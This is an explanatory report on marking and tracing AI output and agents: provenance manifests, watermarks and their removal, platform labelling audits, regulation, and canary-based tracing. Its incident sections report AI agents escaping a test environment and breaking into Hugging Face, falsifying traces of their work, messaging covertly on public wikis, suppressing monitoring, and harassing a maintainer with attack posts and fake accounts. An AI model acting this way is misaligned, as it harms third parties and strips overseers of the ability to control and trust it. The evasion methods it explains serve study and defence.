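A picture or post that an agent produces can circulate for years. AI companies mark such output mainly by attaching a signed record of the file's history or by hiding a statistical pattern (a *watermark*) in the content. Most social media sites strip the signed records from uploaded files. Watermarks survive better in pictures than in text, but they usually identify a model and not the account or agent that used it.

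### A hotel picture and two edits

Suppose the booking agency's agent advertises a hotel with a generated picture of a sea view that the hotel doesn't have. A disappointed guest wants to know who made the picture.

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each record in its specification, *Content Credentials*, is a *manifest*, which contains statements about the file, a hash of the content, and a signature over both. When someone edits the file, the editing software adds a new manifest that refers to the previous one.

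In the table, a word stands in for the picture, and the toy hash from the flight example stands in for SHA-256.

| Step | Picture | What the new manifest records | Hash | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An image generator makes the picture | SEAVIEW | "Created", by a trained model | 18 | The generator's vendor |
| The agent crops it | VIEW | "Opened" and cropped, with the first version as its parent | 26 | The photo editor's vendor |
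| The agent adds a caption | VIEWSALE | "Opened" and captioned, with the second version as its parent | 30 | The design app's vendor |

The guest's software hashes the picture, gets 30, and finds that this matches the newest manifest. It can't recompute 18 or 26 because the file no longer contains those earlier versions of the picture, so it relies on the signatures made for them.

C2PA also lets a manifest list a prompt or a starting image as an input. But *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signatures come from the vendors of the tools. The guest therefore learns which three products handled the picture, but not which agent used them or under whose account. *Identity Assertion* also describes an optional addition in which a person or organisation proves who they are and states their role in making the file, but an agency that advertises a sea view that doesn't exist has little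 reason to include this.

The picture would pass every check, because a manifest can be valid even if the picture is misleading. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard's only security claims are that software can detect changes to the manifest and changes to the file outside an "exclusion range" that the hash does not cover.

### Removing a manifest and finding it again

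A screenshot of the hotel picture contains no manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that re-encoding a file also removes the manifest, as do most ways of uploading it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) observes that treating every picture without a manifest as suspicious would require people to attach manifests to genuine content too. Until most cameras attach them, a website that did this would mainly flag ordinary photographs.

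A watermark can help recover a lost manifest. The image generator encodes an identifier in tiny changes to the pixels and stores a copy of the manifest under that identifier in an online repository. Someone who finds the screenshot can extract the identifier and look up the manifest. A forger could copy the watermark onto a different picture, so C2PA suggests also storing a *fingerprint*, a summary of how the picture looks that changes little when someone resizes it. If the fingerprint doesn't match, the manifest probably belongs to another picture. The generator's vendor has to run the watermarking software and keep the repository online, and the method doesn't work for a picture whose maker never took part.

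The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026) describes this combination of manifest and watermark as the most promising way to get reliable results. It also warns of "reversal" attacks, which make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. For example, someone could use an AI tool to retouch one corner of a genuine photograph so that a website labels the whole photograph as AI-generated. The study recommends showing people which part of a picture changed.

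### Counting green words

A text watermark has to work through the choice of words. In a well-known 2023 scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into green and red halves before the model picks each word. It then nudges the model towards green words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green words.

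Suppose an agent writes a 200-word hotel review in which 140 words (70%) are green. Ordinary text would average 100, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1,

so 140 is more than five standard deviations too high. Now suppose someone shortens, paraphrases or translates the review. The paraphrase keeps 30% of the original word pairs, and the other words are green half the time, which gives

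200 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 112

green words on average.

| Text | Green words | Chance that unmarked text has at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| The full review | 140 of 200 | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| Its first 20 words | 14 of 20 | 6% |
| The paraphrase | 112 of 200 | 5% |
| A translation | About 100 of 200 | About 50% |

A website that flagged text at the 5% level would wrongly flag one in 20 human-written reviews, so only the full review gives it usable evidence.

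In 2025 Han and colleagues found that paraphrasing a text, or translating it into another language and back, made Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, much harder to detect. Young and colleagues, who cite that work, conclude that every text watermark is vulnerable to paraphrasing and performs worse on short texts. If the user's agent summarises what the agency's agent wrote, it paraphrases the text and so removes the watermark, even if nobody intended an attack.

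Some text can't carry a watermark because its wording is fixed. An order for an economy seat has to contain the word ECONOMY, even if the watermarking method favours a different word. Computer code is also hard to watermark, because changing a word often breaks the program.

### Invisible characters

C2PA has tried to extend manifests to plain text, which has no separate place for metadata. Its method turns each byte of the manifest into one of 256 invisible characters, called variation selectors, which normally specify which form of the preceding character to display. A 10-kilobyte manifest would add about 10,000 invisible characters to a message as short as "Your flight is booked".

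These characters can survive copying and pasting, but any program that cleans up unusual characters will delete them. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode standard, points out that the method breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a library that implements the method, C2PA recommends it only if no other method is feasible. For source code, C2PA prefers a block of comments, but a programmer who copies a single function out of the file leaves that block behind. In practice, most plain text and code is shared without any mark.

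### One video on eight platforms

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025), Washington Post journalists made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it carried a manifest, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the manifest. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, in a description they had to click to see.

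Later audits used more files but asked a slightly different question: whether the platform added a label of its own.

| Audit | Files | Platforms | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video | 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | 5 | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | 5 | From 14% (Instagram images) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) |
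| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, 59 uploads | 4 | 61% |

Indicator, a publication about online deception, made its March files with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that some failures began when the files were generated, because Meta did not seem to attach manifests to its own AI's output.

In the newest audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the results on 21 September and checked for labels 24 hours later. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 files, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Instagram's rate is far above the 14% that Indicator measured in March, but the two audits used different tools and the newer one was small.

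In many cases, platforms failed to label a file that arrived with a mark. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal, and the other two had only a visible logo. TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files, although OpenAI attaches manifests and TikTok says it reads them.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original signals, including many that the platforms had apparently used to add a label. Only TikTok consistently put its own signed mark into the downloaded files. Someone who saves a labelled video from another platform and posts it elsewhere may therefore be posting a file with no manifest.

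The exceptions were the marks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools look for, including Google's SynthID watermark. These generally survived the platforms' processing, which is good evidence that image and video watermarks can withstand ordinary compression. In August 2026, however, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of 13 companies and that its deliberate attacks had fooled all but one of them.

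Real posts are labelled less often than test uploads, probably because some people remove the marks before posting. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 posts they found by searching for words such as "flood" and "war". They judged 43 to be deepfakes, and 14 of these (33%) had a platform's label. They also describe a 2025 study of TikTok accounts run by AI agents. The accounts' creators had labelled about 30% of the posts, and TikTok had labelled only 1%.

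Platforms are still changing how they label AI content. X began testing automatic detection in November (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). Instagram, by contrast, put more of the responsibility on creators in early December (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*).

### From a watermark to an account

If the hotel picture has a SynthID watermark, the guest can learn that an AI system made it, but may not learn which company's system it was. Rijsbosch and colleagues found SynthID in files from Google, OpenAI and the video company Runway, so the guest might need each company's own tool to find out.

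Young and colleagues say that watermarks usually hold information about a file's origin, or at least a tracking number. If the vendor gave every picture its own number and recorded which account requested it, the vendor could trace a picture to the booking agency's account. The guest would probably need a court order to learn the account holder's name. If the agency had bought access through a reseller, the account would be the reseller's.

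A picture can hold such a number, but a short text often cannot. In the example above, 20 words were too few to tell reliably whether the text had a watermark, which is a single yes-or-no question. Identifying one account among a million would take the answers to about 20 such questions, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

### What the law requires

Three large jurisdictions now require AI companies to mark their output, but they differ on what the mark must identify and whether platforms have to keep it.

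| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | AI Act, Article 50 | AI Transparency Act | Labelling Measures and standard GB 45438-2025 |
| Start date for AI companies | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Content | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video | Images, audio, video and text |
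| What the hidden mark must show | That AI generated or altered the content | The company, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier | That the content is synthetic, the company's name or code, and a content number |
| Must platforms keep it? | No | Large ones may not knowingly strip it, from 1 January 2027 | They must check for it and add their own details |

The EU originally required everyone to comply by 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving existing systems until February 2027, but lawmakers settled on 2 December 2026. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The September audit took place before most of the tools it tested had to comply, so a repeat early next year might find more marks.

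In *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the Commission announced a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, companies should generally mark output in several layers, so that one mark can survive if another is lost. Article 50 also requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to visibly disclose it. The same applies to AI text published to inform people on matters of public interest, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Private individuals are exempt, which Rijsbosch and colleagues think could exclude a large share of social media users.

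Neither the EU's Digital Services Act nor the Commission's election guidelines require platforms to preserve a manifest. The Act requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent labels for deepfakes as one possible measure. The guidelines recommend, but don't require, keeping labels when people reshare a post.

An amendment in October 2025 postponed the start of California's law by seven months from 1 January 2026 and added the duties for platforms. These duties apply only "to the extent technically feasible", so a platform that recompresses every video may argue that it cannot keep the manifest. A vendor that logs the unique identifier with the customer's account could help investigators trace a file to that customer. But the law does not cover text or require the identifier to name the customer.

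China's rules, announced in March 2025, took effect on schedule and demand the most from platforms. A platform must check an uploaded file's metadata for the hidden mark and show users a label if the mark is there. If it finds no mark but detects signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI output. It also adds its own name or code and a new content number to the metadata, so the file can carry a record of both its maker and its distributor. The rules forbid people to maliciously delete or forge the marks, but someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can often delete the code that adds them, leaving no mark for a platform to find.

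## Can an agent be traced if it carries no identifier?

An agent that carries no name, token or mark still leaves records with the websites it visits and, usually, with its model vendor. Connecting these records requires an unusual detail that appears in both. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, two companies found such details largely by accident. Researchers have since proposed a way to plant them on purpose.

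### Two investigations of one attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The test environment was not supposed to have open internet access, but agents got out, looked for information about the test on Hugging Face, and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible. But it didn't know which model the agents used, or whether a vendor hosted that model or the attacker had downloaded it. A later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

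Hugging Face had better evidence than most victims would. While stopping the attack, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server that the agents had been using as a base, and matched them with the company's records. They tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands, so they used a downloaded model on their own computers. They learned in detail what the attacker had done, but not who it was.

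| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into its production systems | Its tests are running |
| 16 July | Announces the break-in without naming a culprit | Has not connected its agents to the break-in |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | Still investigating | Receives an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems |
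| 20 July | Says it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI asks about | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored |
| 21 July | Working with OpenAI | Publicly identifies its own models |

OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains how the two investigations were linked. The agents had stored files in an account at another company, and OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files. They contacted Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of the credentials because an attacker had taken them. It also said that its own investigation had turned up the same storage account and the network name of an internal OpenAI server.

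A credential is a long random string, so two companies are very unlikely to have the same one in their records by chance. But the agents had found some of their credentials on public web pages, where another attacker could have found them too. OpenAI therefore treated the matching credentials as a sign that the two incidents might be the same, and the account and server name as further support.

The server name pointed to OpenAI but didn't prove that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI could have been another victim, or someone could have planted the name to mislead investigators. Hugging Face needed OpenAI to check what the server had been doing.

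OpenAI made the connection only because it asked for help with the credentials, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. This was 11 days after the first action that Hugging Face recovered. If OpenAI had not found the stored files, the two investigations might have stayed separate for much longer.

### Which of the agents did it?

Because OpenAI was both the operator and the model vendor, identifying the company immediately linked the actions to an account and a legal person. Linking them to particular agents took longer. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", as if there had been only one.

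In August, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published the results of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. They belonged to a group of about 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

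The agents had named themselves, which helped the investigators follow them, but nobody had made sure the names were distinct. One agent called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and another agent with the same task later chose a very similar name. An investigator who confused the two would have attributed both agents' work to one of them.

The second of these agents sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to it. The messages recorded a kind of delegation chain that no person had authorised. An investigator would have to decide whether responsibility for a given action lay with the agent that carried it out or the one that assigned the work.

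Access to the agents' transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test, and OpenAI (2026) said much the same on 21 July. Wijk and colleagues, who received more than a thousand transcripts, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

The agents also tried to remove or falsify some traces of their work. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In its technical report, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two findings may concern different copies of the records, but they are a good reason to compare an operator's logs with evidence from other sources. OpenAI did not pay Wijk and colleagues, but it could remove non-public information from their report.

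Knowing which agents are responsible does not guarantee that anyone will stop them. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in the research systems, which they correctly traced to a run of the same hacking test. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

### Traces on public websites

Outsiders have found traces of other OpenAI agents without access to the company's records. On 4 September, four researchers reported that agents had been leaving each other messages on old, publicly editable wikis. The activity began on 11 May, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). The agents were taking a timed test of web research and used the wikis to share answers.

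Most of the messages were on DSEWiki, a dormant German site for programmers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the total at 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names. A moderator deleted some of them as spam on 2 June. The moderator could see every edit but had no obvious reason to suspect that AI agents had written them, let alone agents from a well-known company.

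The evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was suggestive but not conclusive. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that agents signed pages with names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and that server logs pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Anyone could have used such a name, and Azure has many other customers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* describes the agents as "apparently linked to OpenAI".

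OpenAI later acknowledged the activity on the German wiki, which settled the question for that site. Reuters, in a passage Willison quotes, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks and had not disclosed it. A victim may therefore depend on a company that already knows the answer and has reasons not to share it.

Volunteers soon found more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. His group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of this lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not connect most of the new sites to any company. Similar wording can suggest that the same group of agents wrote messages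 on two sites, but it doesn't reveal whose agents they were.

A third set of traces did lead back to the July attack. Staff at a startup called Parse learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. While looking for signs of this, they found public web links in which agents had stored pieces of data. One set of links contained details of Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's internal server.

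Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes more than 80,000 items that a group of researchers decoded. Hugging Face confirmed that the items matched evidence from its own investigation. It had known that the agents used services of this kind, but it had not known about this collection of links, which had been public for more than two months.

This confirmation is stronger evidence than the names on the wiki because it came from a second organisation's private records. The outside researchers could not have copied those records, and a prankster imitating OpenAI's agents would not have known what was in them.

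### A lawsuit with no dispute over attribution

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the alleged practices.

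OpenAI had already identified the agents as its own, so California does not have to prove whose they were. The two sides disagree about what the company should have foreseen and prevented. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

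The agents' records could be important legal evidence. OpenAI's earlier alerts and decisions are directly relevant to what it could have foreseen. In August, Gravestein (2026) reported that fifteen attorneys general had told the company to preserve all materials related to the attack. Steptoe, a law firm, suggests that the notes agents leave for one another could also have legal consequences, because parties to a federal lawsuit may have to hand over their data.

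Bonta notes that in October OpenAI reported finding internal agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this during an incident, the company's records might have gaps even if it was willing to hand over everything it had.

### An agent with an anonymous operator

Hugging Face was fortunate that its attacker belonged to a large company with security staff and detailed logs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting program matplotlib, did not have that advantage in February 2026. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code, and he closed the request because the project had reserved that task for human contributors. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name.

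The agent had signed the post, so it was easy to link the two. The agent also had an account on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work. But Shambaugh couldn't tell from the name or the account who was running the agent, and anyone could freely install the software behind it on their own computer.

According to Shambaugh, someone later contacted him anonymously and claimed to be the operator. This person called the agent a social experiment and said it had switched between models from several vendors so that no single company could see everything it did. A vendor that noticed something odd in its own logs might therefore have seen only part of the agent's activity. Shambaugh still did not have the name of a legal person he could hold responsible.

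Accounts can also mislead people about how many agents are involved. In October the UK AI Security Institute reported on a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. A maintainer in that position might think several people had independently taken the same side. They would need to know who controlled the accounts, and a service's records may not show this if they contain only separate registrations.

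The institute had run the test itself, so it could connect the accounts to its own model runs. It published what happened and said that no harm had resulted. A malicious operator would have had the same records but a strong incentive not to disclose them.

### Planting a code for an agent to read

Chocron and colleagues propose tracing an agent by planting distinctive content, which they call a *canary*, where the agent will read it. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants the canary, and the model vendor then searches its logs for the session that received it. The method does not require the operator's cooperation.

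Take their example of the price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's servers. The search could work like this:

1. The authorised body has the company add a made-up product code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, to the page it sends this visitor. The agent reads the page at 10:04.
2. The body sends the code to the main model vendors and asks them to search their logs from 10:02 to 10:06.
3. Each vendor looks for the code in the text that its customers sent to its models during those four minutes.
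4. The vendor that finds it can warn the customer, suspend the account, or give investigators the customer's details if the law allows.

The short time window keeps the search cheap, because the vendor only has to look at sessions that were active then.

Unlike a watermark, which marks a model's output, a canary marks its input, so the vendor's records contain the evidence alongside the customer's account.

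The method is easiest to use on an agent that answers messages, because the authorised body can put the code in a reply. If the agent chooses its own destinations, someone has to guess where it will go next and plant a code there. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the code, but no one else comes under suspicion.

In tests, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they placed in conversations or in a web server's replies to a hacking agent. Codes on ordinary web pages were harder to recover, because many agents extract or summarise a page before their main model sees it. Even when another language model did the extracting, each of the eight codes they highlight got through more than 60% of the time.

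An operator who wants to avoid detection can remove anything that looks like a code. In the hacking tests, the agent solved 46% of its exercises without a filter, but 27% with a general filter for tracking codes and 9% with one designed to look for canaries. Chocron and colleagues don't rely on this drop in performance, because an operator can often reword a page in a way that destroys the code but keeps the meaning.

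Any long, unusual string that an agent has read can serve the same purpose, even if nobody planted it. The credentials that OpenAI and Hugging Face compared on 20 July worked much like an accidental canary. Hugging Face could have asked vendors to search for the stolen credentials as soon as it cancelled them. But there was no established way to make such a request, and OpenAI would have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

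### Signals that survive rewording

To trace operators who try to hide, Chocron and colleagues use features of the content's meaning or style instead of exact codes. In a conversation, these features might include the speaker's mood, choice of topic or way of talking. Rewording a message often leaves them in place.

One feature, such as an angry tone, is not enough to identify a session because many sessions share it. The authorised body therefore picks several features at random from a longer list and includes them all in what the agent reads. The vendor uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise these features, and reports any session that contains enough of them.

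Suppose that each of five features appears in 10% of ordinary conversations, independently of the others. If the vendor looked for only one, 1,000 of every 10,000 conversations would match by chance. The probability that a conversation contains at least three of the five is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

which gives about 86 chance matches in 10,000.

In the real tests, the list for conversations had 30 features, which allows 142,506 different sets of five. The operator might know the whole list, but not which five someone had picked. The table shows how often the search found the right session when it required three of the five features in conversations and four of the five in the other tests.

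| What the agent was doing | No evasion | Operator rephrases everything | Operator knows the list and rewrites those features | Ordinary sessions that match by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a conversation | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Reading web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Solving hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Rephrasing alone did not help the operator much, but knowing the list helped a lot in conversations. A web page tends to repeat its purpose in its headings, menus and text, so the operator may miss some places where a feature appears, while a short message has fewer places to check.

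Using more features made the search harder to evade. With nine features instead of five, the vendor still found 84.7% of conversations after the operator rewrote them. The rewriting also damaged the messages, which became about twice as long and lost 28% of their names and 27% of their numbers. An agent that books flights or runs a scam needs those details. Chocron and colleagues did not measure this damage in the five-feature test, so it is unclear how much the operator damaged its messages when it reduced detection to 19.2%.

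An operator could also discard any conversation that contained too many features from the list. With nine features, of which the vendor required six, the operator would have had to discard 84% of ordinary conversations. A scammer would then need to start about six times as many conversations to keep the same number going. This may be a serious obstacle for someone who telephones people, but less of one for someone who can send a million messages at almost no cost.

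### One right answer and 150 wrong ones

A false-match rate of 1.5% sounds low, but it applies to every session the vendor searches. Suppose that 10,000 conversations are active when the agent reads the canary. One is the right one, and the search wrongly flags about

9,999 × 0.015 ≈ 150

of the others. The right conversation is on the list 96.4% of the time, but any particular conversation on the list has less than a 1% chance of being the right one. If the authorised body does not know which vendor to ask and sends the request to ten vendors of this size, it should expect about 1,500 false matches.

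Stricter rules shorten the list but miss more of the conversations that the search is meant to find.

| Test | Features required | False matches among 10,000 sessions | Chance that the right session is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 150 | 96.4% |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 20 | 79.0% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 1,060 | 96.9% |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 200 | 86.3% |

A vendor should not suspend an account because of one such match. Chocron and colleagues describe the result as a ranked list for staff to review, and 150 sessions are far easier to review than 10,000. But if the operator has rewritten the features, the right session is missing from the list about four times out of five. In those cases, staff would have a list of about 150 innocent customers and could not tell from it that the search had failed.

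Repeating the test can help. If the authorised body plants five new features later in the conversation, about 2 of the 150 innocent sessions should match again by chance. After a third round, the expected number falls to about 0.03, while the right session has a

0.964³ ≈ 0.90

chance of matching all three times. Food investigators shorten a list of suspect lots in much the same way.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but an innocent customer that runs a complaints service could keep matching because its sessions may be full of angry people every time. The agent also has to stay in contact long enough for a second and third attempt.

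### Operators and vendors beyond its reach

If an operator runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no vendor has a log to search. Hugging Face could not rule this out on 16 July. Chocron and colleagues argue that even criminals often prefer hosted models because they are more capable and easier to use. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets. This argument weakens as downloadable models improve, particularly for scams and harassment, which don't require the best model.

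The operator in the matplotlib case would have been easier to find if the anonymous message was accurate. GitHub could have put a code in a reply to the agent and asked model vendors to search their records for it. Switching between models would have kept each vendor from seeing all of the agent's activity, but the vendor whose model processed the reply would have had both the code and an account. If that account belonged to a reseller, the reseller would have had to search its own records too.

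The vendor also has to keep logs, answer requests and report honestly. Chocron and colleagues assume that it does all this and keeps each request secret from the operator. The assumption is reasonable when the operator is an ordinary customer, but in the attack on Hugging Face the vendor would have been searching for evidence against itself.

Nobody has yet published a test of the method on a vendor's real traffic. Chocron and colleagues used 200,000 twelve-turn conversations written by a small language model. Real conversations vary much more, which could raise or lower the number of false matches. The web test used real pages, but the marked pages were longer than the unmarked ones, as were the marked hacking sessions. The extra text may have made the marked examples easier to detect. The false-match rate for hacking agents comes from only 150 sessions, so one more error would have raised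 it by about 0.7 percentage points.

Exact codes depend much less on these details, because a long random string almost never appears in the wrong session. They would suit the many cases in which an operator has made a mistake and is not trying to hide. If the operator is determined to hide, the search is more likely to produce a list of suspects, which investigators then have to check against payments, network records and any other traces the agent left.

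## Who can require attribution, and what does it cost in privacy?

Signatures, delegation tokens and shared logs help only if operators use them. Operators who expect complaints have the least reason to use them, so someone else has to require it. Several bodies could try, because each controls something that agents need.

| Who could require it | What it controls | Whom it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
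| Legislators | Fines and access to a national market | Operators abroad with no business in the country |
| Courts | Damages after harm | Operators nobody can name, or who cannot pay |
| Payment networks | Card and bank payments | Agents that pay in cryptocurrency or do harm without buying anything |
| Large platforms and content delivery networks | Access to the sites they run or protect | Agents on other sites, or inside a customer's browser |
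| Model vendors | Accounts for hosted models | Operators who run downloaded models on their own computers |

The requirements have different gaps, so one can cover cases that another misses. Someone running a downloaded model in another country may be out of reach of legislators and vendors, but still needs the airline's website and a way to pay for a ticket. If that person's agent only posts abuse on small forums, probably none of the five can stop it.

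Liability can even reward hiding. Suppose an agent causes $2,000 of damage. An operator with good records always has to pay, while one that hides is caught one time in ten. Their average bills are $2,000 and $200. To remove the advantage, courts would have to charge the hidden operators they catch

$2,000 ÷ 0.1 = $20,000,

which some could not pay. Legislators could instead make a website liable for harm by unidentified agents that it admits. The website would then have a reason to ask for identification, though it might simply shut agents out.

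Pressure from large companies can also work without a law. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, which became normal largely because the companies that run browsers and search engines pushed for it. The paper suggests that websites could slow down visitors that fail a test for being human, unless they show an agent ID. But software keeps getting better at passing such tests.

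### Logging duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Companies that provide these systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 19), as will organisations that use the systems (Article 26).

None of this applies yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, which says legislators wanted companies to have technical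 standards before the rules applied. The Act's labelling duties for AI output started sooner.

An agent that books flights is not on the Annex III list, so these articles do not help the user with the wrong ticket. Even for a recruitment agent, the articles do not require the company to give outsiders a hash of its log or use an identifier that other companies recognise, so a company could comply fully and still hold a log that nobody can connect to anyone else's.

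### Identity codes in China, proposals in the United States

China has done more to build identifiers for agents than to require them. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three government bodies issued guidelines on agents in May 2026. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* says the authorities plan a national registration platform that would give agents digital IDs. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes this more cautiously as research into such platforms. The guidelines also support writing mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security, according to a translation by Sinocism.

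Seven national standards followed in June, covering identity codes and identity management, among other things. They are meant to make agents' activity traceable throughout, according to Lu's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (2026). Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026) reports that state television described a unified framework for all agents. But the standards are guidance, and by late July the organisers had issued only about 2,000 codes, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

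In September Xiamen became the second city, after Beijing, to test a network that registers agents and checks their identities. In *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026), one of the network's planners told Xiamen Daily that it should establish who an agent is, whom it represents, what it can do and who is responsible if something goes wrong. He also described the network as a way for China to gain influence over the rules.

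American proposals are narrower. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system that would include AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) compares this to a digital birth certificate. Cossa was talking about agents on government systems, and his proposal would put no duty on private companies. His office planned to start testing tools in the autumn. NIST's advice to give each agent its own identifier is voluntary.

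A proposal in Delaware could make attribution less useful. In July the state introduced a plan for a new legal entity, the "Artificial Intelligence Company", according to Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), who wrote up an August workshop on rules and infrastructure for agents. They warn that people could use legal personhood for agents to escape liability. A claimant might correctly trace an action to a company run by an agent, then find that the company has no money.

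### Should checks rise with the stakes?

People show identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash in a shop. Hadfield and colleagues argue that checks on agents should vary in a similar way, with the strictest for actions such as opening accounts, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. Chan and colleagues also favour IDs mainly for high-stakes actions, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

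Asking for identification only when a mistake would be serious is a sensible way to limit the burden. A check is about as burdensome for a $5 purchase as for a $9,000 one, but a mistake with the larger purchase does far more damage. An airline could let anyone's agent search for fares and ask for identification only when the agent buys a ticket.

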